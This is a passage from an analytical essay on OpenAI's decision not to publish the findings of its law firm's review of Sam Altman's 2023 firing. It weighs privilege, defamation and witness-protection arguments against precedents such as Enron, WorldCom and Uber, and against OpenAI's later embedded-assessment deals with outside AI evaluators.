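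One argument against publishing is that boards routinely make decisions on evidence outsiders never see. D'Angelo's support for Altman is a decent reason to think the new board's confidence was sincere. But two OpenAI boards had reached opposite decisions about Altman within days, so outsiders who generally trust directors still wouldn't know which ones to trust.

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, tried to fill the gap with *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. The groups drew on legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and news stories, and said they had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, pointed out that much of the material had already appeared in the press. The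 groups argued that a company with OpenAI's mission should hold itself to an unusually high standard.

The OpenAI Files can show that many people have accused Altman of dishonesty, but not that the accusations are true. Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), nevertheless treats repeated lying as established by the research. WilmerHale was much better placed to find out whether the accusations were true. If its findings favour Altman, keeping them private hurts him too, because nearly all the detail the public has comes from his accusers.

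### The exchange of May 2024

Eleven weeks after OpenAI published the summary, The Economist ran *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, by two of the directors who had fired Altman (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. They wrote that the board had fired Altman because his long-standing behaviour had undermined its oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols.

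Toner gave examples two days later in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that, besides the launch of ChatGPT, Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest. She said he had given the directors inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well the processes were working. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could no longer believe what he told them.

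The programme asked Altman for a response, and Taylor replied instead. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the issues, repeated the summary's list of concerns that had not motivated the prior board, and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. The newsletter Transformer wrote that Taylor "didn’t actually rebut anything she said", which is correct, since the list leaves out what Altman told his own directors. The employees' letter is good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but few of them could have known what he told the board.

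Taylor and Summers then replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist, writing that the review's findings had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. OpenAI had published a narrower finding, that the prior Board's decision "did not arise out of" concerns about product safety or security. Taylor and Summers had turned a finding about why the directors acted into one about whether they had good cause. WilmerHale may have told the committee both things, but nobody outside can check. This is the clearest case of harm from withholding the findings, because the only people who had heard them were using them in a public argument against people who couldn't cite them in reply.

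Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, accused Taylor and Summers at the time of attacking a straw man, since the prior Board had complained about candour and never claimed an immediate safety emergency (*Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*). But Toner's complaint about the safety processes, like Murati's later testimony, concerns both candour and safety. Marcus also thought readers could "safely conclude" from the summary that Altman's actions had contributed to the loss of trust, because OpenAI would otherwise have blamed the directors' imagination. That is plausible, but he infers a lot from an omission.

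Taylor and Summers did offer some evidence of their own, writing that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. They were in a position to know, but their experience began after the events in dispute, when he had good reason to be careful. They could also fairly object that Toner, who told the programme she couldn't share all her examples, was choosing which to share. A point-by-point answer might have drawn OpenAI into arguing about every episode in public. But OpenAI could still have said which of her allegations the lawyers had examined, without naming any witnesses.

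### What a charity owes the public

Marcus objected to defensive statements from OpenAI's board because a tax-exempt nonprofit, pledged to benefit humanity, controlled the company. He would have expected such statements from the board of an ordinary business.

The argument for publishing has a sound legal basis. Shareholders who distrust a company's directors can sell their shares, vote, ask to inspect certain records or sue on the company's behalf. The people a charity is meant to help usually have none of these rights, and the law leaves it to the state attorney general to act for them. When those people are all of humanity, publication partly substitutes for the oversight that investors provide in a company.

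American law doesn't require a charity to publish its lawyers' findings. It must make its annual tax return public, and an attorney general can demand documents from it in private. The argument is therefore about what OpenAI ought to do, and its strength depends partly on what OpenAI had led people to expect. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, a digest of another outlet's story, the company had dropped an earlier commitment to openness. The digest suggested that access to OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy could have shown how much power the new board had over Altman's outside investments. The directors might honestly believe that a public fight over old grievances would damage OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, but they should then be able to explain that belief, and so far they haven't.

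### What confidentiality protects

OpenAI has given no public reason for its handling of the findings, so any account of its motives is inference. Critics and defenders tend to conflate three choices that may need different justifications: having no written report, declining to publish an existing one, and publishing conclusions without the evidence for them.

The most sympathetic argument for secrecy is that it protects witnesses, who speak more freely about a serving chief executive when they don't expect to be quoted in a newspaper. This supports withholding names and interview notes. It gives much less support to withholding a general account of what the lawyers found, and almost none to having no report, because directors could have read one in confidence. The argument is also harder to make if, as the interviewee complained, WilmerHale offered no confidential channel. Some potential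 witnesses also had few other ways to speak publicly. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project quote a May 2024 Vox article on exit agreements that barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life, at the risk of losing their vested equity. For anyone bound by such an agreement, an anonymized report might have been the only safe way to make their evidence public.

Privacy is also a reason to withhold some details. Employees who complained about a manager, or were the subject of a complaint, didn't choose to become public figures. Removing names usually helps, although in a company of 770 people colleagues could guess some of them. That risk might justify keeping accounts of individual episodes short, but it doesn't justify leaving out the standard the lawyers used to decide whether Altman's conduct required removal.

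The risk of a defamation suit is a limited argument against publishing. If OpenAI published a finding that someone had lied, that person could sue, and the company would have to be ready to defend the finding as true in court. Altman is a public figure, so under American law he would have to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A little-known employee would have an easier case. OpenAI can reduce the risk by leaving people out or by describing evidence without accusing anyone. The risk comes mainly from publishing a report rather than writing one, because lawyers who report to their client in confidence have strong protection from such claims.

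### How privilege works in an internal investigation

Privilege is probably the most important reason for companies to keep investigations private, and the leading case is *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, discovered that a foreign subsidiary might have bribed officials. Its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers and interviewed employees, and the tax authorities then demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what lower-level employees tell the company's lawyers at their superiors' direction to help the company get legal advice, because these employees often have the information that lawyers need. It rejected a lower court's view that privilege covered only the small group of senior people who direct a company's response to legal advice. The Court also gave strong protection to lawyers' notes of what witnesses said.

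Privilege under *Upjohn* doesn't cover the underlying facts, so Toner can describe what Altman told her even if she also described it to WilmerHale. OpenAI could publish its own chronology of the firing, based on ordinary emails and board records, without disclosing the lawyers' advice. For privilege to apply, federal courts in California also ask whether the primary purpose of the communications was legal advice, and an opponent might argue that this review existed mainly to reassure investors and staff.

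An investigator's oral briefing to its client and a written report to the same client have essentially the same protection. Telling outsiders about the findings can waive that protection, even if no documents are handed over. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), lawyers for the cable maker General Cable had interviewed witnesses about accounting errors in Brazil and then summarized twelve of the interviews aloud to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A federal magistrate judge in Florida held that this waived work-product protection for the notes and memos of those interviews, just as handing them over would have, because the Commission was a potential adversary. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, and it wouldn't apply to WilmerHale's briefings to Taylor and Summers, who were the client's representatives. Taylor also didn't recount any interviews to reporters in March 2024.

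A dispute at Baylor University is closer to OpenAI's situation. The law firm Pepper Hamilton investigated how Baylor had handled reports of sexual assault and briefed its regents orally. In 2016 Baylor published thirteen pages of findings along with the firm's recommendations. When former students sued, a federal judge ruled in 2017 that the university had waived attorney-client privilege over the investigation, but let it withhold the lawyers' work product. OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to know about this ruling, and it may explain why OpenAI's seven sentences of findings contain no witness's account and no specific episode. Revealing less of what its lawyers said gives a company's opponents less basis to claim that it waived privilege. The risk was immediate because Musk had first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the summary came out.

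Privilege is therefore a good reason to withhold a full report and a weaker reason to publish only conclusions. It explains the lack of a written report less well, because a confidential report to the committee would also have been privileged. Having no report does prevent leaks, and it leaves no finished document to hand over if a court finds that privilege was waived. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said he and his colleague had confirmed that the findings were "kept to oral briefings", but that alone doesn't show who made the choice or why. The motive might have been to limit litigation risk, to save time and money, or to avoid leaving a record of damaging evidence.

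### Enron, WorldCom and Uber

Some boards have published all or nearly all of their findings. In February 2002 a special committee of Enron's board released a report of about 200 pages on the partnerships that Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, had used to enrich himself and distort the company's accounts. In June 2003 WorldCom's special committee published an even longer report on the accounting fraud at that company. Both reports named executives, set out the evidence and criticized the companies' boards. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, one of the two firms that merged to form WilmerHale in 2004, was counsel to both committees.

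Enron and WorldCom published reports by WilmerHale's predecessor while facing far more litigation than OpenAI did, so legal risk doesn't make publication impossible. But the two cases are a poor guide to what OpenAI should have done. Both were listed companies that had gone bankrupt after huge accounting frauds. Investors, creditors, prosecutors and Congress all wanted an explanation, and the executives most responsible had left. OpenAI was private and solvent, with its chief executive back at work and no finding of fraud against him. Unlike Enron by then, it also had a business to lose by publishing.

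Uber in 2017 is a better match because it was also a private company with a powerful founder in charge. After the engineer Susan Fowler wrote about sexual harassment there, Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling, whose team included former US attorney general Eric Holder. The lawyers interviewed more than 200 people. Uber's board adopted all of their recommendations and published them in June, but withheld the underlying report. The first recommendation was to reassign some of the responsibilities of the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, who resigned about a week after publication.

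Uber published its lawyers' recommendations but not the evidence behind them, so the case is no precedent for full disclosure. Readers could still infer the problems from the proposed remedies. OpenAI published its lawyers' conclusions about the firing but no recommendations from them, and it announced governance reforms without linking them to anything the lawyers had found. The investigations also had different subjects, Uber's workplace culture and a single decision by OpenAI's board. But recommendations can reveal a good deal without identifying a witness, and if WilmerHale made any, OpenAI could have published them with fairly little risk.

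### Publication rights agreed in advance

OpenAI has since accepted a different arrangement for outsiders who examine its AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disclosed in June that the earlier terms gave OpenAI the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information. OpenAI had informally agreed to check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

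In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff will work inside the company for limited periods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published before the six-week pilot, describes what Transluce planned to assess and expected to publish.

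Researchers have also criticised these terms, telling NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Outsiders still depend heavily on OpenAI's permission. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had just fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group.

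OpenAI couldn't simply have copied the terms into its contract with WilmerHale, because a law firm owes its client confidentiality, and a right to publish its findings would undercut legal privilege, one of the main reasons to hire lawyers. But OpenAI could have promised at the outset to publish a redacted report, or hired a separate investigator to write one for the public. It could also have let WilmerHale describe the limits of its own work, as Apollo can. Without quoting any witness, the firm might then have stated what questions the committee had asked it to answer, whether witnesses could speak in confidence, and whether it would put its findings in writing. That would have resolved much of the later dispute over whether Taylor and Summers had narrowed the inquiry, and people would not have spent two years asking for a report that apparently never existed.

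Such terms might still have revealed little about Altman, because OpenAI could have redacted much of the evidence about individuals as confidential. Their main advantage is that the parties agree on them before anyone knows the result, whereas Taylor and Summers decided how much to publish after hearing the findings. The outgoing directors were in the best position to demand firmer terms on 21 November 2023, while Altman still needed their agreement to return. They insisted on an investigation, but Platformer's account of what they won doesn't include a right to have it published.
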